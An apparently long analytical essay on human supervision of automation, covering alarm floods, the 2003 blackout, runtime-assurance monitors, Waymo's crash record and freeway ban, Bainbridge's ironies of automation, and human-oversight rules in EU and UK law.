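Norman cites the overuse of alarms as a poor way to inform people. Each instrument typically has one threshold, and sounds a buzzer or flashes a message when the reading crosses it. This works when only one thing goes wrong. But the parts of a power station or refinery are connected, so a single failed pump can push dozens of pressures, levels and temperatures past their thresholds within seconds. Engineers call this an alarm flood. The number of alarms then depends more on how connected the plant is than on how many faults it has.

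At Three Mile Island, 100 alarms went off within minutes. The operators could not suppress the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," one operator told the President's Commission. The firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it.

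Computer screens later made alarm floods easier to produce. On an old panel, each alarm needed its own wiring and space, and adding one often meant giving up another. Adding an alarm in software takes almost no money or effort, and some installers habitually set alarms at 20% and 80% of every instrument's range.

The usual guides to how many alarms one operator can handle are now EEMUA 191, from a British association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard for the process industries.

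| Situation | Guidance for one operator |
|---|---|
| Normal running, acceptable | About one alarm every 10 minutes, or roughly 150 a day |
| Normal running, most that is manageable | About two every 10 minutes, or roughly 300 a day |
| Normal running, very likely unacceptable | More than one a minute |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Up to 10 is manageable, 20 to 100 is hard to cope with, more than 100 is excessive |
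| Time spent in flood, meaning more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes | Less than 1% |
| Share of alarms at each priority | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

An operator who receives ten alarms in ten minutes has a minute for each, enough to read it, check a display or two and respond, but with a hundred alarms the operator has only six seconds for each. High-priority alarms should be limited for the same reason. If 5% of the 150 alarms a control room receives in a day are high-priority, there are seven or eight, few enough for operators to take every one seriously. If half were high-priority, there would be 75, too many for the label to mean much.

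ISA-18.2 also restricts alarms to abnormal conditions that need a timely response from the operator. A message that a standby pump has started as planned belongs in a log. Applying this test removes a lot of noise, and software can remove more by hiding alarms that merely follow from one already showing. But somebody has to decide beforehand which alarms follow from which, and an unforeseen fault may not fit those rules, so the software may hide the alarm the operator needs. A control room can therefore meet every target in the table and still leave its operators uninformed.

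### When the alarms stop

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, failed without giving the operators any sign. The Register (2004) reported that the official investigation listed this failure among the direct causes of a blackout that cut off power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada.

The sequence below follows the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) and its interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* (November 2003).

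| Time | On the network | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 13:13 | Voltages are low | An operator is already worried and asks for more voltage support |
| 14:14 | | The alarm software stops working, and nobody notices |
| 14:32 | A line has briefly tripped and come back | A neighbouring company telephones about it, but FirstEnergy has had no alarm |
| 15:05 | A first high-voltage line touches a tree and shuts down | No alarm |
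| 15:32 | A second line fails | No alarm |
| 15:41 | A third line fails | No alarm |
| 16:05 | An overloaded fourth line, Sammis-Star, shuts down and the cascade begins | |

An hour passed between the loss of the first line and the loss of Sammis-Star. During that hour the operators could have cut off some customers to relieve the remaining lines. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, they did not know the three lines were out and took no action.

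Silence from an alarm system normally means that all is well, but it can also mean that the software has failed, so operators need a way to tell the difference. Engineers can have the alarm program send a regular pulse to a separate monitor, which raises a warning if the pulse stops. An independent display of the network would also have helped FirstEnergy's operators. The task force criticised the company for having no backup tools to show them the state of their lines when the main tools failed.

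Two chances to catch the fault did not depend on any of this. The phone call at 14:32 described an event that should have set off an alarm, but nobody concluded that the alarms were broken. FirstEnergy also lacked an effective contingency analysis, which could have shown the operators how little margin they had left as the afternoon went on.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the North American body responsible for grid reliability, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. It attributes the blackout to decisions and omissions by people and organisations, which could have been corrected before that day. This is a fair judgement about responsibility, because software does fail and somebody should have planned for it. But how the software failed matters a great deal to a designer. FirstEnergy's operators had no reason to think that they were missing anything, whereas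 a crew whose screens had gone blank would have started telephoning other control rooms at once.

### Testing whether more information helps

Accidents show what can go wrong when operators lack information, but not that supplying it works, because nobody reports the blackouts that a good display prevented. Experiments can provide some of the missing evidence.

Norman's proposed remedy is for automation to keep people informed about what it is doing. Human-factors researchers now call a similar idea transparency. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested transparency in three experiments with licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant's control room.

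In the first two experiments, the displays showed the activity of automation that acts on single components, such as the interlocks, controllers and protections for a particular pump or valve. Crews appeared to perform better when they could see this activity, as the principle predicts. In the third experiment, the automation carried out operating procedures that a crew would normally work through themselves. Separate displays represented it as a kind of agent, and the benefit did not appear.

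One possible reason is that some automation is harder to follow. A controller that holds a valve half open has a simple state, which fits beside the valve on the diagram the operator already uses. Automation that works through a procedure has a goal, a current step, conditions it is waiting for and reasons for skipping steps. Following all that may take an operator nearly as much thought as doing the job. The separate displays may also have been the trouble, since they gave the crews one more place to look. The third experiment changed both the automation and the way it was shown, so its results can't separate these explanations.

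Displays helped with the small, local automation that industry has used for decades, but not with automation that takes over whole tasks. This is a problem for control centres because supervisors of driverless fleets and similar systems will mostly be watching the second kind. One failed replication does not prove that transparency cannot work with such automation, and Skraaning and Jamieson advise designers to be cautious but do not tell them to give up. The result is still evidence against assuming that Norman's repair gets no harder as the automation does more.

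### The command centre in Bradford

Crews in a simulator know they are taking part in an experiment, and nobody is hurt if they make a mistake. Bradford Royal Infirmary, a hospital in northern England, provides a test with real patients. In 2019 it opened a command centre with screens, refreshed every three minutes, that showed bed capacity, the state of the emergency department, transfers, unfinished discharge tasks and patients at risk of getting worse. In *Evaluating the safety and patient impacts of an artificial intelligence command centre*, McInerney, McCrorie and colleagues (2022) expected the centre to improve situation awareness, decisions, patient flow and patient safety.

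*Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) compared outcomes before, during and after the introduction of a command centre at Bradford. The study used 203,807 emergency admissions at Bradford and 291,018 at nearby hospitals in Calderdale and Huddersfield, which had no command centre. Its analysis of the screens and their activation alone found no statistically significant change in any of the safety measures.

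A second analysis included the wider reorganisation around the centre, which began with a programme to improve patient flow in July 2018, ten months before the first screens. After adjustment for trends and the pandemic, mortality at Bradford was 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points lower in every phase than at the start. Mortality at the comparison hospitals also fell, by 1.3 to 3.1 points, and the difference between Bradford and those hospitals was not significant in any phase, so the fall at Bradford is not evidence that the reorganisation reduced mortality.

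Readmissions within 72 hours fell at Bradford by 2.7, 2.5 and 2.0 points in the first three phases, with a smaller, non-significant fall in the last. At the comparison hospitals they rose from the second phase onwards. But Bradford's unadjusted rate dropped from 8.2% to 6.8% during the patient flow programme, before the hospital had any command centre screens, and then stayed between 6.7% and 6.9%. Most of the later difference in trend came from the comparison hospitals, where the rate roughly doubled from under 3%. The screens may have helped Bradford avoid a similar rise, but something local to the other hospitals would explain the figures just as well.

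The pandemic reached Britain within months of the centre's activation, which makes every later figure harder to interpret. A display can also affect deaths and readmissions only indirectly, since staff could have become much better informed and still lacked the spare beds or nurses to act on what they knew.

Bradford's screens, like the displays at Three Mile Island, could also differ from what had actually happened. They relied on what staff had typed into the electronic records, so a discharge task that had been completed on the ward could still appear unfinished until somebody recorded it. In related work, the researchers also found no improvement in patient flow, which was the main way the centre was supposed to make patients safer.

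## The case for systems that act safely without a supervisor

At Three Mile Island and in Ohio, trained operators sat at their consoles for an hour or more without recognising what was wrong. Advocates of assured autonomy conclude that nobody's life should depend on what an operator notices, while those who favour control centres think the consoles should have been better.

### Human error, near and far

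Most of the statistics for this view come from roads. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, reported 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013 and attributed more than 90% of crashes to human error. Alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and tiredness in 2.5%. Computers don't drink or get tired, but they make mistakes of their own, so replacing drivers would prevent fewer than 90% of crashes. Kalra and Paddock think automated cars may do worse than people in some conditions.

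These figures describe drivers, not supervisors, so the argument relies on the further point that someone watching a screen can be as tired or distracted as someone driving. A remote supervisor also depends on a communications link, and a storm or power cut that gets cars into trouble may take down the phone network too.

The legal scholar Smith wrote *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* after Waymo robotaxis stopped in intersections during a San Francisco power cut. Smith wants planners to prepare for lost communications and for remote assistants who have more requests than they can answer. He also offers a test of how much a car depends on those assistants. A car counts as highly automated if it keeps moving safely while it waits for an answer, or brings itself to a fallback state. If it just pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in a lower class.

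### What assurance consists of

Engineers begin by defining the machine's operating domain, the conditions in which it may work. For a robotaxi, these might include certain streets, dry or wet weather but not snow, and a maximum speed. Outside the domain, the machine should either stay off or go to its fallback state. A narrow domain makes the rest of the work easier because engineers have fewer situations to test.

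They then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the machine is safe enough to use in that domain. Writing the argument down lets other people check it for weak steps. In its safety case, Waymo aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk", and it assesses each new combination of software and hardware before releasing it.

Much of the evidence comes from testing. In one study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is a good test of whether software repeats human mistakes, but it can't reveal mistakes that only software would make, because human drivers haven't had the crashes those mistakes would cause.

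According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), careful design, testing and mathematical verification cannot guarantee that a system that learns from data will meet only situations its makers anticipated. Engineers therefore add runtime assurance, which checks the system's behaviour while it operates.

### One switch from start to finish

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that a duplicate computer, the traditional protection against a faulty one, can share the original's design fault, especially when both learn from data. For example, if a neural network cannot recognise a fallen motorcyclist, a copy of it will fail in the same way.

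The Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance, pairs a complex controller with a safety controller. The complex controller does the normal driving and performs well, but nobody can fully verify it. The safety controller is simple enough for engineers to prove what it will do, and may only be able to brake. A monitor switches control to the safety controller before the machine crosses a safety limit.

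*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one rule for the monitor. At each check, the monitor calculates what could happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. If any possible outcome is unsafe, the monitor switches to the safety controller immediately.

Suppose a driverless shuttle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a barrier, and the monitor checks twice a second. The brakes can slow the shuttle by 4 metres per second every second, and the complex controller can at worst accelerate it by 2. In the half-second before the next check, the shuttle could then cover 5.25 metres and reach 11 metres per second, from which it would need another 15.1 metres to stop. The complex controller may therefore continue only if the barrier is more than about 20.4 metres away.

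| Distance to barrier | Worst case after one more half-second | Controller for the next half-second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | Stops 9.6 m short | Complex |
| 25 m | Stops 4.6 m short | Complex |
| 20 m | Hits the barrier | Safety |

The safety controller takes over 20 metres from the barrier and brakes at once. The shuttle needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it stops 7.5 metres short of the barrier. The monitor doesn't have to predict whether the complex controller was about to brake anyway, and nobody in a control centre has to see the barrier.

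The guarantee depends on its assumptions. On ice the brakes might provide only a quarter of the assumed braking force, and the shuttle would need 50 metres to stop. If the sensors miss the barrier, the monitor never switches to the safety controller. The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the monitor and safety controller must run correctly.

A cautious monitor will sometimes interrupt a complex controller that is operating safely. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that the complex controller can operate only in states from which engineers can certify the safety controller to recover. Engineers can instead use a filter that continually adjusts unsafe commands, but this can make the controls chatter, or flip rapidly back and forth.

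Unlike a shuttle, an aircraft in flight can't simply stop, so its backup controller has to keep it flying and may be too complicated to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a solution in which the machine stores its most recently computed safe path and returns to it when necessary. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that checks made during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In their case study, the checks prevented collisions among groups of F-16 fighters even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

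### When a supervisor stops helping

Whether a human supervisor is a useful extra layer of protection depends on how often the supervisor makes things worse. At Three Mile Island, the automatic pumps would have saved the core if the operators had not turned them down.

Suppose that a machine has *p* dangerous failures per hour. A supervisor catches a share *c* of them in time, but causes *e* new ones per hour by intervening wrongly. The risk with a supervisor is

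*p*(1 − *c*) + *e*

and the risk without one is just *p*. Supervision therefore helps only while *pc* is greater than *e*, or in other words while *p* is greater than *e*/*c*. If the supervisor catches 90% of failures and causes 0.00002 per hour, the break-even point is a *p* of about 0.000022. The table shows the same example per million hours.

| Machine's own failures | Failures with a supervisor | Effect of supervision |
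|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 | Risk falls by 88% |
| 100 | 30 | Risk falls by 70% |
| 22.2 | 22.2 | None |
| 10 | 21 | Risk roughly doubles |
| 1 | 20.1 | Risk is about 20 times higher |

A supervisor who catches nine in ten of the machine's failures also causes 20 failures, so the total can never fall below 20, however good the machine becomes.

The values of *c* and *e* are illustrative, and defenders of supervision can reasonably dispute both. Interlocks can block the worst commands, and a supervisor who can only hold a train at a platform has few ways to cause a crash. If *e* were ten times smaller, supervision would help until the machine's failure rate fell to about 2.2 per million hours. The formula also counts only live interventions, so it leaves out the benefit when a control centre withdraws a whole fleet after one machine fails, which lowers *p* for all the others.

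Operators who rarely intervene lose practice, so the share of failures they catch, *c*, may fall as the machine improves. If they catch only 30%, supervision stops helping once the machine's failure rate drops to 67 per million hours.

Removing a supervisor based on the formula alone would be a mistake, because somebody first has to show that *p* is that small.

### How much driving it takes to prove safety

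Kalra and Paddock worked out how far cars would have to drive to demonstrate that. If a car has a chance *F* of failing in any one mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than *F*, testers need a clean record so long that a car with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of achieving it. This gives

*n* = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − *F*)

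which is close to 3/*F* when *F* is small. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so matching them takes about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

That is the most favourable case. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and even a record with no deaths would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Estimating a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. The estimate would take longer if the cars were safer, because deaths would be rarer.

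*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that estimates in the billions of miles, including RAND's, rely on the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The 275 million figure doesn't use the normal distribution, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

Injury rates are much easier to study than death rates because injuries are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet needs only about 4 million miles without an injury to show that its rate is lower. Showing that a machine is below the break-even point of 22 failures per million hours takes about 135,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred machines could complete in eight weeks. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove, before release, that developers' cars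 would kill fewer people than human drivers do. Since then, one company has driven nearly 275 million miles, mostly carrying paying passengers.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
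|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo researchers, including Kusano and Scanlon, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. They calculate the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. They count crashes regardless of who was at fault. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so the researchers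 raise the human injury rate to compensate. That adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars from several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

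Some of Waymo's advantage may come from empty cars and slower roads. About half the Waymos in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Nearly half the Waymo crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers had no mileage figures by speed limit, so they could not adjust for this. But empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo's cars also had far fewer crashes that set off airbags.

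Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, argues that we do not yet know. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagrees, but accepts that analysis from outside the company would be more credible. The insurance institute's study now provides some outside analysis, which makes Zipper's position harder to defend for the streets where Waymo has driven most.

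People also disagree about which drivers to compare the cars with. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating the human average does not make a car "safe", because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A robotaxi may instead replace a sober professional. The group Impact NYC reported that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire fleet, but Miller (2026) rejects the claim. Waymo says the public data needed to compare its cars with professional drivers do not exist.

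Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that robotaxis should be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the association of state highway safety offices complains that the public expects flawless machines while accepting human drivers' safety record. People will go on crashing while we wait for a much better car, but that justifies using robotaxis only where the evidence shows that they are safer.

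Waymo's cars can request remote assistance, so their safety record is not quite that of machines without supervisors. It is strong evidence that a car can steer and brake more safely than the average driver without anyone approving each move, but weaker evidence that nobody needs to be available to help.

### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after cars entered construction zones, and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Freeway trips gradually resumed from late July.

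On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic, The Straits Times reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and barred it on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

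None of this contradicts the crash figures, which exclude freeways. The November incidents would not have appeared in them anyway, because they caused no collisions or injuries. But a construction worker who jumps clear of a robotaxi has still been in danger. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes another kind of harm that crash reports rarely capture: a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. A CNN analysis, reported in Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of rides are uneventful.

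Shneiderman's list of surprises included construction zones and directions from police, and Waymo had tried to fix how its cars handled construction zones. Runtime assurance offers limited help here, because a monitor can keep a car out of a closed lane only if the system recognises that the lane is closed.

Waymo later issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the vehicles off freeways. The other followed a crash in May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer told it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from view, and the car rolled forward into a collision.

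Assured autonomy prescribes staying out of any part of an operating domain for which the evidence fails, in this case freeways. But Waymo had already put freeways back into the domain once, after corrections that proved inadequate, and a regulator had to remove them again. The regulator was acting as a human supervisor, over days and weeks instead of seconds.

### Evidence that goes out of date

Reimer also objects that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so a car on the road today may differ from the ones that drove many of the 271 million miles. At five million miles a week, a fleet would need more than a year to drive 275 million miles, and its developers would be unlikely to leave the software unchanged for that long.

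Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because dividing them would leave too few per release for firm conclusions. It notes that researchers do the same when they study automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers, and that recent miles make up most of its total. Changes between releases can also improve safety. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

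Miles pooled across releases can show that a company's cars have been safe so far, but the case for its newest release rests mainly on the tests the company ran before releasing it. The return to freeways in July shows how much those tests can miss.

### Easier targets

Driverless metros avoid many of these problems because their builders can fix the route and keep other traffic off the track, and because a stopped train is usually safe. But the metros in Sydney and Copenhagen still have staffed control centres, so they are evidence for leaving people out of moment-to-moment control but not for closing the control centres.

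Garmin's Autoland also has a narrow job, which is to choose an airport, fly a small aircraft there and land it if the pilot cannot. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when it took over a Beechcraft King Air that had lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they let the system continue, and it landed the aircraft safely near Denver. One landing is almost no evidence of Autoland's failure rate, but it is an example of a machine serving as a backup for people, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

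Robin Murphy's law, that deployed robots fall short of the autonomy their makers aimed for, fits Waymo's freeway service well. It fits metros and Autoland less well, because their designers chose targets they could reach. A robot that misses its target can still be worth having. Waymo's cars are off the freeways for now, but on city streets they still injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

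## The case that human supervision often fails

Advocates of assured autonomy would remove the human supervisor once a machine is safe enough. Until then somebody has to catch its failures, and critics have long doubted that people can do this job the way designers usually set it up. In the classic statement of this doubt, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can add to the operator's difficulties. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes.

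### Bainbridge's argument, step by step

Designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them from the system. But designers make errors too, and operators have to deal with the results. Designers can also automate only what they know how to specify, so operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support. Most of these tasks involve monitoring the automation or taking over when it fails.

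People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, but somebody also has to notice when the alarms fail, and in Ohio in 2003 nobody did. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

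The operator also has to check a computer that the company installed because it does the job better than a person. Nobody can verify its decisions as fast as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator can tell which ones to accept. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", but that goes too far, because a metro controller who could never calculate a braking curve can still see a bag stuck in a door. Her point is much stronger where correct behaviour is hard to recognise, as in a chemical batch whose temperature should follow a particular curve for hours.

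Operators lose skill when they only monitor a process. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a novice. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. The first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reports a concern that the plants were relying on skills that later generations of operators would never acquire.

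Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to take over from the automation after an alarm doesn't have that time. Something has already gone wrong, so the usual actions may not work, and a clumsy correction makes it hard to tell the fault's effects from those of the correction.

Better automation makes all of these problems worse. Suppose an operator works 1,800 hours a year and engineers make the automation a hundred times more reliable.

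| | Fails every 100 hours | Fails every 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Leftover tasks** | Some familiar faults, some strange ones | Mostly faults that nobody knew how to automate |
| **Watching** | A real failure about every three weeks | A real failure about every five and a half years |
| **Skill** | Regular practice on the job | Almost none outside a simulator |
| **Takeover** | The operator has probably done it recently | It may be the operator's first |

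This is why Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training.

Better automation can reduce accidents even when supervisors catch a smaller share of its failures, but the reduction will be smaller than designers expect if they treat the supervisor's performance as constant. For example, if a machine's dangerous failures fall from 100 a year to 10, while the share its supervisor catches falls from 90% to 30%, uncaught failures fall from 10 a year to 7. A tenfold improvement in the machine has cut uncaught failures by only 30%. A designer who assumed that the supervisor would still catch 90% would have expected one uncaught failure a year instead of seven.

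### The operator who takes the blame

When a supervisor fails in these conditions, people tend to blame the supervisor. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main recent example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers stopped protecting the plane against a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall means pushing it down. The other tried to take over, but neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles the readings went outside the range the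 computer treated as valid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

The case closely fits Bainbridge's account. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated Airbuses and had to take over at a bad moment, with misleading feedback. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

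Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Officially, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot cannot manage the handover, no certified part has malfunctioned, which leaves only the pilot to blame. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though computers now do most of the flying.

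She finds the same pattern at Three Mile Island, and expects it with self-driving cars, including the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. She is a little hard on the President's Commission on Three Mile Island. She quotes its statement that only "human failures" had made the accident a major one, but the commission included the plant's managers and the regulator in that phrase, as well as the operators.

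People don't always blame the operator. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses while indicating to its technicians that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had already spent months on them and traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents.

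Her argument is about fairness and doesn't show that supervisors fail to protect people. A pilot might rescue 99 flights and be unfairly blamed for the hundredth. Unfair blame does affect safety indirectly, because a company that can blame its operators has less reason to fix its displays. Shneiderman, who also blames designers before operators, would agree. But a control centre adds another person who could be blamed for an accident, and its audit trail records everything that person did.

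### Rules that assume a capable supervisor

Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a similar argument about regulation. He examined 41 policies on software used by public bodies, such as programs that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise that a person has discretion to disagree, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

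Green argues that none of these rules provides much protection. A token signature satisfies the ban on "solely" automated decisions. Discretion is useful only if people can tell when the software is wrong, but police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. Explanations are a popular way to make oversight "meaningful", but they can increase people's trust in wrong answers. Training reduces automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, but does not eliminate it. Green mentions a counterexample in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their software's errors.

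He also argues that these rules legitimise bad systems. Because a person nominally checks each decision, an agency can adopt software that it would never trust alone, then blame that person when something goes wrong. If officials would trust a program only with frequent human overrides, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it. He does not want software to decide alone either. He would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works and to get public approval before they use the software.

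Much of this evidence concerns judgements about people, where the reviewer may never find out who was right. A controller who restarts a train usually learns within minutes whether that was the right decision, which makes it easier to learn from mistakes. Green also defines human oversight narrowly, as judgement at the moment a program makes a particular decision, so his criticism does not cover a control centre's slower work, such as withdrawing a faulty model. His point about legitimacy applies much better to control centres. A company could win permission to run a driverless fleet by pointing to a well-staffed control room, without showing that its staff can catch the fleet's failures.

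### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight central to its rules for "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the maker, to design such a system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider must build in suitable measures, specify measures for the organisation using the system, or do both. The overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

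| What Article 14 requires overseers to be able to do | Difficulty raised by Bainbridge or Green |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies | Attention fades when little happens |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The bias persists even after training and explicit instructions |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations can make wrong answers more convincing |
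| Disregard, override or reverse the output | People often override in the wrong cases |
| Stop the system in a safe state | An aircraft in flight has to keep flying |

Article 14 is better than many of the policies that Green criticises, because it recognises automation bias and gives the provider duties instead of relying on the operator's good sense. But operators who know about the bias may still be unable to resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring the organisation that uses the system to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how often supervisors must practise or how many machines one person may watch.

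A lot depends on how regulators interpret "effectively". They will meet much of Green's objection if they demand test results showing that supervisors catch failures, but they will prove him right if they accept a stop button and a training certificate.

They have not had to choose yet, because Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including safety components in electricity supply and road traffic management. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives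 2 August 2028 as the date for completing the main stages.

Manufacturers can also keep selling a type of system that was on the market before the relevant date, as long as its design does not change significantly. A control room could therefore install a new unit in 2030 that never had to meet Article 14.

Article 14 mostly does not apply directly to cars, trains, ships and aircraft, because the Act leaves them to the laws of their own sectors. In 2026 the European Union added machinery to this group and told the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. For many machines that can kill people, a supervisor's duties under European law will therefore depend on how each sector adapts the Act's requirements.

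### Moving responsibility to a company

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that relies on an alert person to catch its mistakes does not qualify, however well it drives.

Once a car passes, a company called the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but keeps other duties, such as having insurance. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

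This removes much of the moral crumple zone, but some of it returns when the car signals the user-in-charge to take over. When the allotted time runs out, that person is legally a driver again, perhaps after an hour of reading and a year with little practice. The Act addresses this danger by requiring enough time for the handover and a car that can cope safely if nobody responds. These protections are sensible, but they do not help someone who responds and then drives badly.

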